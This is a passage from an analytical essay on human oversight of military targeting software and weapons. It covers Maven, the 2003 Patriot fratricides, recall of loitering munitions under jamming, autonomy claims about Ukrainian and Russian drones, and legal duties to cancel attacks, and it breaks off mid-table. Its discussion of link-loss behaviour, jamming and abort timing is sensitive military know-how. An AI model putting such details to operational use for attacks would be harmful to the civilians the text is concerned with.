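Independent evidence is the most promising remedy. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's output and check it independently. Explanations from the machine can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with people who know little about AI. An analyst in the Minab case needed a recent picture of the site, or the remarks a colleague had recorded in 2019, more than an explanation of why Maven had ranked the site so highly.

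After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This is useful, particularly if the function draws on sources outside the main database. But some staff relied on Maven to find outdated records even before it had this function, and they may now check even less themselves. If a separate team studies the civilian surroundings of a target, staff are less likely to assume that the software does that work.

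The order of work also matters. For at least a sample of targets, an analyst could examine the evidence before seeing the software's assessment, as participants in the experiments did. This would take longer, but it would show how often people reach the same conclusion as the software on their own.

Forced delay has less evidence behind it, since neither experiment tested it. An extra ten minutes won't help an analyst who has nothing new to look at. The risk of losing the target also varies. A building that has stood for years will usually still be there tomorrow, so a minimum review time for fixed sites seems reasonable. Staff can check those sites before a war starts, even if planners want to strike quickly, as the Americans did to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A rocket launcher may drive away during the delay, and a commander would have to accept that some will escape.

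Training probably helps, although a short course could do harm if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge of AI increases reliance on it. Their study compared different people at one time, so it can't show how one person's reliance changes as they learn more. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To do that, they need to know how the particular system fails, for example that it may treat a ten-year-old record as current.

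An army could test all these measures by occasionally adding a false target to the list and counting how often analysts refuse it, with a separate safeguard to keep any false target from reaching a weapon. If analysts refused 19 of every 20 false targets, the commander would have good reason to rely on their approval. An army accused of approving targets in 20 seconds could also publish the result.

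## Can a supervisor stop a weapon that fires on its own?

An analyst may need twenty minutes to check a proposed target, but an incoming missile can arrive in less than a minute. Weapons that defend ships, bases and troops against missiles therefore often have a mode in which they fire unless somebody stops them. The human supervising this mode is "on the loop", able to veto a shot but not required to approve it. The best-documented case is Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

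### What the operator sees and can switch off

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, software classifies whatever the radar detects, but the battery doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

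The operator sees each object only as a symbol on a radar display. The symbol shows how the software has classified the object, for example as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home on radar, so one on the display may well be heading for the battery. The operator can query the object's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device on friendly aircraft that should answer automatically. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which keeps the battery from firing in any mode.

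Hawley's main complaint is that once automatic mode is on, operators have few ways to influence how the software chooses what to fire at.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where its software is more likely to misclassify something. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for people to do step by step. According to Hawley, the Army came home far too confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

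Warships carry similar systems, including the short-range gun Goalkeeper and its American counterpart, Phalanx. Aegis connects a ship's radar to its longer-range missiles and can automate everything from tracking to firing, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents. All else being equal, a gun gives its supervisor more time to watch an incoming missile, because it can't fire until the missile is near. But a supervisor who wrongly vetoes the shot has hardly any time to correct the mistake.

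### How long a veto takes

A supervisor can prevent a particular shot only if:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time to transmit the order < time left

The time left runs until nobody can take the shot back, which is earlier than the moment when the enemy missile would arrive.

In this example, a radar first detects an incoming missile 24 km away. The missile would arrive after 80 seconds at 300 metres a second, or after 27 seconds at 900. The battery needs some of that time to respond. Its software takes 5 seconds to track and classify the missile. Its interceptor, which flies at 1,000 metres a second, must hit the missile at least 3 km from the battery and needs 3 seconds to fly that far. The defenders therefore cannot use the time the missile would take to cover the last 3 km, which is 10 seconds at the lower speed and about 3 at the higher. These figures and the supervisor's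 reaction times below are invented.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it arrives | 80 s | 27 s |
| Left after tracking | 75 s | 22 s |
| Left for a person if the battery fires once, as late as it can | 62 s | 15 s |
| Left for a person if the battery must be able to fire again after a miss | 52 s | 0 s |

The last row includes 5 seconds to establish that the first interceptor missed. If a supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice, 12 to judge and 2 to act, and the order takes 1 more to reach the launcher, the total is 20 seconds. That is fast enough for the slower missile, but too slow for the faster one even if the battery fires only once. To get a second chance at the faster missile, the crew has to fire the first interceptor as soon as the software has classified the target.

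The supervisor has even those 62 seconds only if the battery waits to fire. If it fires as soon as it has classified the missile, the supervisor can only abort the interceptor in flight. The interceptor would reach the slower missile in about 17 seconds and the faster one in about 10, so this supervisor would be too late for both. Designers could give people more time by making the software hold fire until the last safe moment, but the battery would then lose its second shot.

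If a person is too slow, the battery holds its fire in semi-automatic mode and may let a real missile through, while in automatic mode it fires and may kill a friendly pilot. When the supervisor has only a few seconds, the choice of mode therefore matters more than anything the supervisor does afterwards.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not respond, and the crew fired in self-defence.

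The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, three times as long as the imaginary supervisor needs, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes took about four minutes and also got it wrong. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little about false alarms or the missiles that Iraq had.

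The crew also had very little information they could use to correct the software. Its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

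It also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of the aircraft's route and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

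It isn't entirely clear whether the crew approved this shot or failed to veto it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval. But Hawley blames the Army's use of automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". The difference may not have mattered much, since people who have learned to trust a system's classifications will probably accept them in either mode.

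### The American F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy battery and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders had already tried to make Patriot safer after the loss of the Tornado by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody had taken a second look.

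On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery did too. The people at all three sites grew more confident because the others agreed, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

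The radars' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar equipment can make the same error in several places. *Machine Failing* attributes the false track to Patriot radars operating close together. When they followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second radar may have helped create the false track it seemed to confirm.

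Hawley gives a different account, in which the officer directing the battle at battalion level saw the false track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found the F/A-18.

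The two accounts conflict on whether anybody meant to fire. Central Command also said that no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile after launch. Both could be true if the Army didn't follow the recommendation. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

If Hawley is right about the order, the safety measure contributed to the accident. With the launchers on standby and the software in automatic mode, an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have been a better way to get a second look, at least at objects slow enough to allow one.

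### Which human decision mattered most

The Tornado might have survived if the missile crew had waited, and the F/A-18 would have survived if the launchers had stayed on standby. Those were the last human decisions before each shot, but the crew were doing what the Army had taught them, and the officer, on Hawley's account, didn't intend to fire.

The most important decision was probably the Army's earlier choice to rely on automatic operation and train crews to trust it. That choice contributed to both losses and suited the war poorly. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each engagement. The panel thought heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, but Iraq didn't launch any on that scale.

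Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Yet two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. An accurate anti-tank weapon can hit mostly civilian vehicles on a busy road for the same reason.

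In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned the Army about the dangers of automating air defence. A member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Operational tests had also shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to *Machine Failing*, nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

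According to that article, the decisive choices were made even earlier, in a development process that goes back to at least 1985. The manufacturer, Raytheon, got feedback from operators only when the design was nearly complete and too expensive to change. Hawley recalls that an insect landing on one early control panel could change the settings. More experienced crews probably would not have made much difference, according to the article, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the software.

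This may be too pessimistic about the Tornado. The crew only needed to hold fire long enough to see whether the object's path changed, without working out what it was. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have done so. They would have been taking a serious risk, though, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been getting closer while they waited.

### What changed afterwards

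After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Patriot launched nothing more during the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. This control was nearly as crude as automatic mode, since a ballistic missile may arrive before permission is given. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

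The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system repaired, because it had performed badly in many exercises, and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

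Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot isn't always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of command that decides on engagements, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it barely lengthened training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

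### Boredom and lost skill

After the losses in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was hardly exaggerating. The roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the war had nine missile engagements between them in 30 days, an average of about one per battery every 200 days. Wrongful engagements averaged about one per battery every 900 days, and because operators work in shifts, most of them would never see one.

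Hawley explains why people are bad at this job. Watching a screen where nothing unusual happens is mentally hard, and few people can stay alert for long. A system that works correctly for months also encourages its operators to stop checking it. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and take longer to understand it. Both delays count in the veto condition, so a bored supervisor who needed 20 seconds in a test may need well over 30.

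The loss of skill is slower and harder to see. Operators who rarely control an engagement themselves forget how, yet the cases left to them are the difficult ones that the software handles badly. Hawley argues that supervisors often need more training as automation increases, because they must understand how the software reaches its results to know when to overrule it. Many people assume they need less. After 1991, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

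Exercises can help if they contain surprises. Before 2003, Patriot crews mostly practised fixed drills, which taught them to carry out the procedure correctly rather than to ask whether the target was real. Simulators are similarly limited, because it is difficult to train people for extreme situations that the exercise's designers haven't thought of. Shorter shifts would probably improve attention, but they wouldn't improve skill.

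Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubts that anyone can train a crew well enough to supervise such a system reliably. His evidence is mostly long experience with one weapon rather than a controlled comparison of crews. Still, he made his main prediction eleven years before the accidents, which is a good reason to take him seriously.

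### The first wrongful shot and the next

The Dutch councils noted that a supervisor who is too late to prevent the first wrongful shot can still shut the weapon down before the next. If a software fault would cause ten wrongful shots, stopping the weapon after the first prevents nine.

To prevent another wrongful shot, the supervisor first has to discover that the last one was wrongful. Hawley doubts that the crew that shot down the F/A-18 knew for certain what they had hit. People also have to know what to shut down, and do it before the next shot. Commanders had ten days between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F/A-18. They acted in that time, but their remedy left the batteries in automatic mode.

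A more recent accident shows how short the interval can be, although this time people decided to fire. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses Aegis, was helping to defend an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. Shortly afterwards, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

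The crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The people on watch didn't know that the ship's IFF was failing. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also points to rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's investigators held the captain responsible and concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

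The Gettysburg case suggests that changing the mode can only help so much, since people who decide each shot themselves still need independent information. Semi-automatic mode would have helped a Patriot crew that had some way to find out what the aircraft was. Without that, it would mainly have let them wait.

### When weak supervision is good enough

Hawley doesn't oppose automatic air defence. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that tries to judge each one may be overwhelmed, and a crew that trusts the software too little may hold back shots it needs. Failing to fire can be deadly. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception, and a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, compared with the three aircrew who died in the shootings of 2003.

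Missiles also raise fewer legal problems than most targets. An incoming missile is military by nature and has nobody on board, so if the software has classified it correctly, nobody needs to judge whether the target is a civilian or wants to surrender. Debris may still fall on people, but few are at risk far out at sea. In those conditions, a weapon that fires too quickly for a supervisor to have a real chance to veto can be acceptable, provided that people decide when to switch it on and can switch it off.

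This argument depends on keeping aircraft out of the way. The crew of a lone warship under missile attack may be confident that everything flying fast and low towards them is hostile, but the crew of a battery under the approach to a busy air base can't assume that. Commanders could keep the weapon in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic only after a warning of a missile attack, with the airspace closed. They could also allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, which fly very differently from aircraft. That would have helped the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because the false track in the F/A-18 case looked like a ballistic missile.

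Speed is a weaker argument for automatic fire in the newer guns that shoot down drones, because many drones are slow. A drone detected at 2 km and flying at 40 metres a second takes 50 seconds to arrive, which may leave time for a person to approve the shot. The argument becomes good again when many drones come at once, because if 20 arrive together, a single supervisor has 2.5 seconds for each.

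Numbers alone don't make the shots safe, however. A gun that protects a power station or a column of vehicles may fire low over streets and houses, where bullets that miss could land. There may also be birds, civilian drones and the army's own drones in the sky, some of which may have no IFF. Losing a cheap drone matters much less than losing a pilot, so an army could reasonably tolerate shooting down some of its own drones, but it shouldn't tolerate a gun that can mistake a person on a roof for a drone or aim so low that it hits people in the street.

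Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify for a gun at a fixed site with empty ground around it, especially if the mount physically can't point below a safe angle. In a town, a supervisor with 2.5 seconds per drone can't make up for the absence of those limits. If a commander can't guarantee them, the gun should fire only with a person's approval, even though some drones will then get through.

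## Can a weapon be recalled after launch?

The supervisor of an automatic gun may have a few seconds to stop a shot. A cruise missile or a loitering munition can fly for an hour or more before it strikes, and in that time people may change their minds or civilians may arrive at the target. People can still intervene only if the designers built in a way to do so and a signal reaches the weapon.

### Ways to stop a weapon in flight

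Most methods of recalling a weapon after launch need a data link, a radio or satellite connection between the weapon and its operator. The operator can use the link to order the weapon to disarm itself, or to stop attacking and circle. The link should also send images back, because an operator who can't see what is happening will rarely have a reason to give the order.

Operators can redirect some weapons to a new target. If the aim is only to spare the old one, an empty field will do.

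A drone is harder to call off once it is diving, because it has to pull up before it hits the ground. If it needs 100 metres of height to pull up, an order that reaches it below that height comes too late, even if the link is good.

Some weapons can destroy themselves in the air, on command or under conditions that designers set in advance, but the fragments still fall. Disabling the fuse avoids the explosion but leaves a live warhead on the ground. A timer can also end the mission after a set number of minutes.

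Timers and automatic self-destruction work without a link, but a ten-minute limit does nothing for a bus that arrives in the ninth minute.

### A missile, a Tomahawk and a Harop

| | Simple fire-and-forget missile | Tomahawk Block IV | Harop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The person who fires | Mission planners | An operator watching through the drone's camera |
| Link after launch | None | Two-way satellite link | Two-way data link, about 200 km |
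| What people can still do | Nothing | Send it somewhere else | Call off the dive and try again |

The US Navy has had the Block IV Tomahawk since 2004. According to *Tomahawk*, a fact sheet from the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), operators can redirect the missile in flight to any of 15 targets stored before launch, or to any other GPS coordinates. It can also circle over an area until operators give it a target. At about 880 km/h, a Tomahawk takes 68 minutes to fly 1,000 km, so operators who learn something new during the flight may well have time to redirect the missile.

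A missile that can be redirected in flight will still hit the wrong target if nobody learns of the mistake in time. If the missiles that hit the school in Minab were of this type, somebody could have turned them away, but the people who had approved the target still believed it was a military site.

The Israeli Harop looks much like the Harpy. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) says that it has a camera instead of the Harpy's radar-seeking sensor, and an operator instead of automatic targeting. It flies to its search area by itself, and an operator with several Harops in the air can then choose one to search and attack with. IAI's brochure, *HAROP* (2025), lists a flight time of nine hours and says that a remote operator can abort the attack, after which the drone goes back to circling.

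IAI also advertises the drone as immune to satellite navigation jamming. That helps the drone track its position, but the operator's order travels over a different link, and IAI doesn't say in the brochure how well that link resists jamming.

IAI's later Mini Harpy can also home on radar, but it has a camera and an operator. Janes quotes the company's promise of control up to the last moment, "including cessation of attack at any stage". If that is accurate, a radar-homing weapon can have an abort function. The original Harpy lacks one because IAI designed it that way, perhaps for good reasons at the time.

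### The last ten seconds of a dive

Suppose a drone starts its dive 2 km from the target and flies at 50 metres a second. The dive takes 40 seconds. If the link fails for the last 500 metres, nobody can stop the drone during the final 10 seconds.

The operator's reaction time also matters. The imaginary supervisor of an air-defence battery needed 20 seconds to notice a problem, judge it and get an order through. A drone operator that slow, with a link that lasts 30 seconds, can respond only to problems that become visible in the first 10 seconds of the dive. A perfect link would extend this to only the first 18 seconds, because the drone still needs its last 100 metres, or 2 seconds, to pull up. An operator who is already watching the target closely and needs only 3 seconds could respond to anything that appears in the first 27 seconds with the failing link, or the first 35 with the perfect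 one.

A bus travelling at 36 km/h covers 100 metres in 10 seconds, enough to take it from outside the blast to the middle of it. Still, 10 seconds is a short time to be without control. A Harpy NG that searches for nine hours cannot be recalled during that time, which is more than 3,000 times as long.

### What the drone does when the link fails

The link tends to fail during the final approach, when the operator has the last chance to call off the attack. Defenders often place jammers near whatever they want to protect, and a low-flying drone can lose its signal behind a hill or a building. The dive itself can also break the link. The Hornet, an attack drone that Ukraine uses, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that steep descents and abrupt manoeuvres can make the antenna lose the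 satellite.

Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does if it loses its link to the operator. It can continue the attack, fly home or destroy itself. If it has enough fuel, it can also circle and wait for the signal to come back.

Flying home spares the people near the target, but the drone has to find its way, often without satellite navigation, and it carries a live warhead back towards its own side. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. When it loses satellite navigation, it can either return or fly on through the jammed area until the signal reappears.

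Programming a drone to destroy itself when it loses contact with its operator is the most reliable way to prevent an unsupervised attack, but it makes a cheap jammer a complete defence. An army that loses every drone this way will soon ask for different software. If the drones continue the attack instead, jamming no longer protects the target, but it still prevents the operator from stopping the attack if a civilian approaches.

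A compromise would let the drone continue only if an operator had already marked the target, and only for a set time after the last contact. At 50 metres a second, a 15-second limit covers the last 750 metres. A jammer with a range of 2 km would cut contact too early for the drone to reach its target, so a state at war would probably choose a longer limit. Whoever sets the limit decides how much time may pass between the last human decision and the explosion, and the commander should know what that limit is.

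The choice matters more for a drone that finds its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), adapting a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, rank human control in five levels. A weapon that loses its link in flight moves from the fourth level (human on the loop) to the fifth (human out of the loop). Where jamming is likely, commanders should plan the mission as if they will not be able to stop it.

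### Homing on a chosen target

Reports from Ukraine often use "autonomous" both for drones that keep flying at an object an operator has marked and for drones that look for an object to attack. Only the second kind are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, which doesn't count locking on to a pre-defined target.

Many Ukrainian drones now have "target lock", Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider in August 2026. Zhluktenko is a former drone operator who works as an analyst for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays his account, a person finds a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The software then keeps adjusting the course, even if jamming cuts off the video or the commands. Zhluktenko also said that all the systems on the battlefield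 at the time had a human in the loop to a significant degree.

Russia has similar drones. The developers of the Tyuvik say it strikes by itself after operators have determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that the institute thought in June 2025 that neither side was using drones with artificial intelligence at scale. That no longer seems true of Ukraine, at least for target lock.

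Murdoch (October 2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran drones can navigate without help by comparing the terrain with stored pictures. This makes them harder to jam. It doesn't mean that they search for targets, because a drone can use pictures to reach a place that a planner chose.

Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Operation Spider's Web, is harder to classify. Ukraine says that drones which lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the airfields and the routes. It is unclear from the public account whether each drone was programmed to find one particular bomber or any aircraft on the base. The difference may matter little to civilians when the target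 is a military airfield, but if the software could attack any aircraft it found, it was selecting the target itself.

### Searching for a target

Claims that drones search for their own targets are more common than good evidence for them. The best-known case of 2025 is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, examined its parts and concluded that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U carries a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive with stored images and a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators can also fly it manually through a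 connection that uses a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card.

The hardware shows that the V2U could run such software, but not how well the software recognises anything. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* makes its assessment conditional on effective training. The HUR also has an interest in warning Ukraine's allies about Russian weapons, although unlike most commentators it has had the wreckage to study. A Ukrainian officer made a similar claim about the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone. TechSpot reports that he called it "a digital predator" that identifies targets and selects the most important ones, but his description isn't a test result.

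In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a Ukrainian facility, and investigators found only a camera and a computer in the wreckage, without the usual control antenna. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, quotes the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who expects navigation, target acquisition and attack to become fully autonomous in the future. A person may have picked this drone's target from a map, but if the drone carried no receiver, nobody could have recalled it after launch.

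Ukraine's Hornet may belong in either group. Zhluktenko describes it as a drone with target lock. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told FRANCE 24 that its guidance lets it "independently select its target" once over Russian territory, even without a connection. They could both be right if different units use different software, or if Barros used "select" loosely. This matters because the Hornet flies far behind the front. FRANCE 24 examined 13 videos of its strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 km from the line, on roads that civilians may also use.

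Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the Hornet's cameras can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average. At 50 metres a second, the speed used in the earlier example, the Hornet would reach the target 6 to 10 seconds later. Militarnyi also mentions misses in which the automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles. An operator who has lost the video feed can't correct such errors.

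*Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* groups many such systems under "last mile" autonomy, including some that take over only when communications fail, and argues that they often aren't properly autonomous weapons. That argument is fair for target lock but less convincing for a drone that starts searching when its link fails, because an enemy can trigger the search by jamming the link. The CCW expert group's definition is also based on what a system can do, so it would cover such a drone even while its link is working.

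### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts place the first autonomous attack on people in Libya in 2020. In a 2021 report, a United Nations panel of experts described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters there that year. It mentioned remotely operated drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

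"Find" implies a search, which would make the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon in that mode. But the panel was describing how people had programmed the weapons. It didn't identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 chose a victim without an operator, or say that anyone had died in such a strike. Its sentence about the pursuit also covered ordinary armed drones, so it is unclear which weapon hit whom. The manufacturer, STM, has said the drone can't attack unless an operator orders it to.

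Later writers have often dropped these uncertainties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents Libya as one of the first documented cases of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, and dates it to 2021, the year of the panel's report. The panel's wording supports a claim about what the weapon could do. An autonomous attack may have taken place, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

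### Is an abort necessary?

ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* say that meaningful human control requires a way to abort an attack quickly. Asaro, speaking for ICRAC in 2019, asked for this in every attack. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner committee had already answered such demands in 2015, saying that older weapons had no way to abort an attack.

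Read literally, ICRAC's condition would rule out rifles and artillery. A shell can be in the air for 40 seconds, and the gun crew cannot stop or redirect it. If a drone with target lock loses its link for the last 10 seconds, its crew has still had more control than the gun crew. The Dutch reply is therefore a good defence of target lock, and of most fire-and-forget missiles.

The case for doing without a recall function is weaker for a weapon that searches for its target, because its crew may need to abort the attack if the software picks the wrong thing. The history of weapons without recall is a weak guide to whether modern ones need it, since early projectiles such as catapult stones could not have been fitted with a radio.

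An abort function carries risks besides an enemy hijacking the link. Commanders who expect to be able to recall a weapon may launch it on thinner evidence, then lose the link. Automation bias may also keep operators from using the function. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp still want states to build in a way for humans to intervene and to encourage its use.

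The value of an abort depends mostly on how often it works. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores human control over cyber weapons and gives half marks to an abort that depends on a channel that may be unavailable. For a drone, that score is too generous if the link nearly always fails in the dive, and too harsh if it fails once in a hundred flights. Armies could measure how often the link fails and tell their commanders.

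ICRAC would have a stronger case if it called for the ability to abort an attack whenever the target or its surroundings could change between the last human check and the strike. Rifles and most shells would meet that standard as they are. A drone that searches a populated area for an hour could be launched only with a communications link that works nearly all the time.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

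Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that it is unlawful. The ICRC summarises this as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a crew cannot stop a weapon because its link failed 10 seconds before impact, it does not breach this duty.

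The duty depends on what "becomes apparent", so an army could avoid it by using weapons that send back no information about the target after launch. The ICRC's reading closes part of this gap by requiring attackers to keep collecting information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In its view, neither instructions issued in advance nor a technical feature such as automatic deactivation is enough on its own.

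The treaty doesn't expressly require an abort function. The ICRC comes close to finding such a requirement when it writes that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that the user can monitor and deactivate them in time. It would require weapons without this ability to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that switches them off when they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. But it also asks states to put supervision and deactivation into a new treaty, which would be less urgent if existing law clearly required them.

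Armies are already obliged to choose weapons that keep civilian harm low. If an army has a munition both with and without a link that lets people stop it, the ICRC thinks this rule may in some circumstances require the version with the link. It may even require a different kind of weapon. The rule has less effect if the state saved money by not buying links, because commanders can choose only from the weapons they have. They could still be obliged to call off the mission, but that would be their only careful option.

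Jensen and Sharp note the view, which Jensen has defended, that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis but not necessarily by a human. On that view, software could fulfil the duty to cancel an attack by recognising a school bus and breaking off the weapon's dive. But a classifier that has mistaken a bus for a tank will probably do so again half a second later, so the software would need a second sensor or a separate classifier to have much chance of noticing the error.

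In 1907, states agreed that unanchored contact mines at sea must become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Nobody could recall these mines, but the rule limited how long they stayed dangerous. A similar rule could require drones to disarm themselves a fixed time after their last contact with an operator. An hour would be far too long for a drone over a town, so states would have to negotiate a limit in seconds.

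## Can the company that supplies the software stop its use?

A drone operator who wants to call off an attack may depend on a satellite link that belongs to a private company. Companies also own the cloud computers that store armies' intelligence, and they make the models that analyse it. Some can disable their products after delivery. Whether a company can do this depends mostly on whose computers the product runs on.

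### What a supplier can do after delivery

A supplier can enforce the contract, for instance by suing a customer who breaks a ban on certain uses. It can withhold updates, which leaves the old version working but less useful as the enemy changes its equipment. It can also close a customer's cloud account. A communications company can refuse to connect terminals outside a set area. The maker of a language model, software that responds to requests in ordinary words, can train the model to refuse some requests or add a filter that blocks them.

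| | Software on the supplier's own servers | Software on a closed military network |
|---|---|---|
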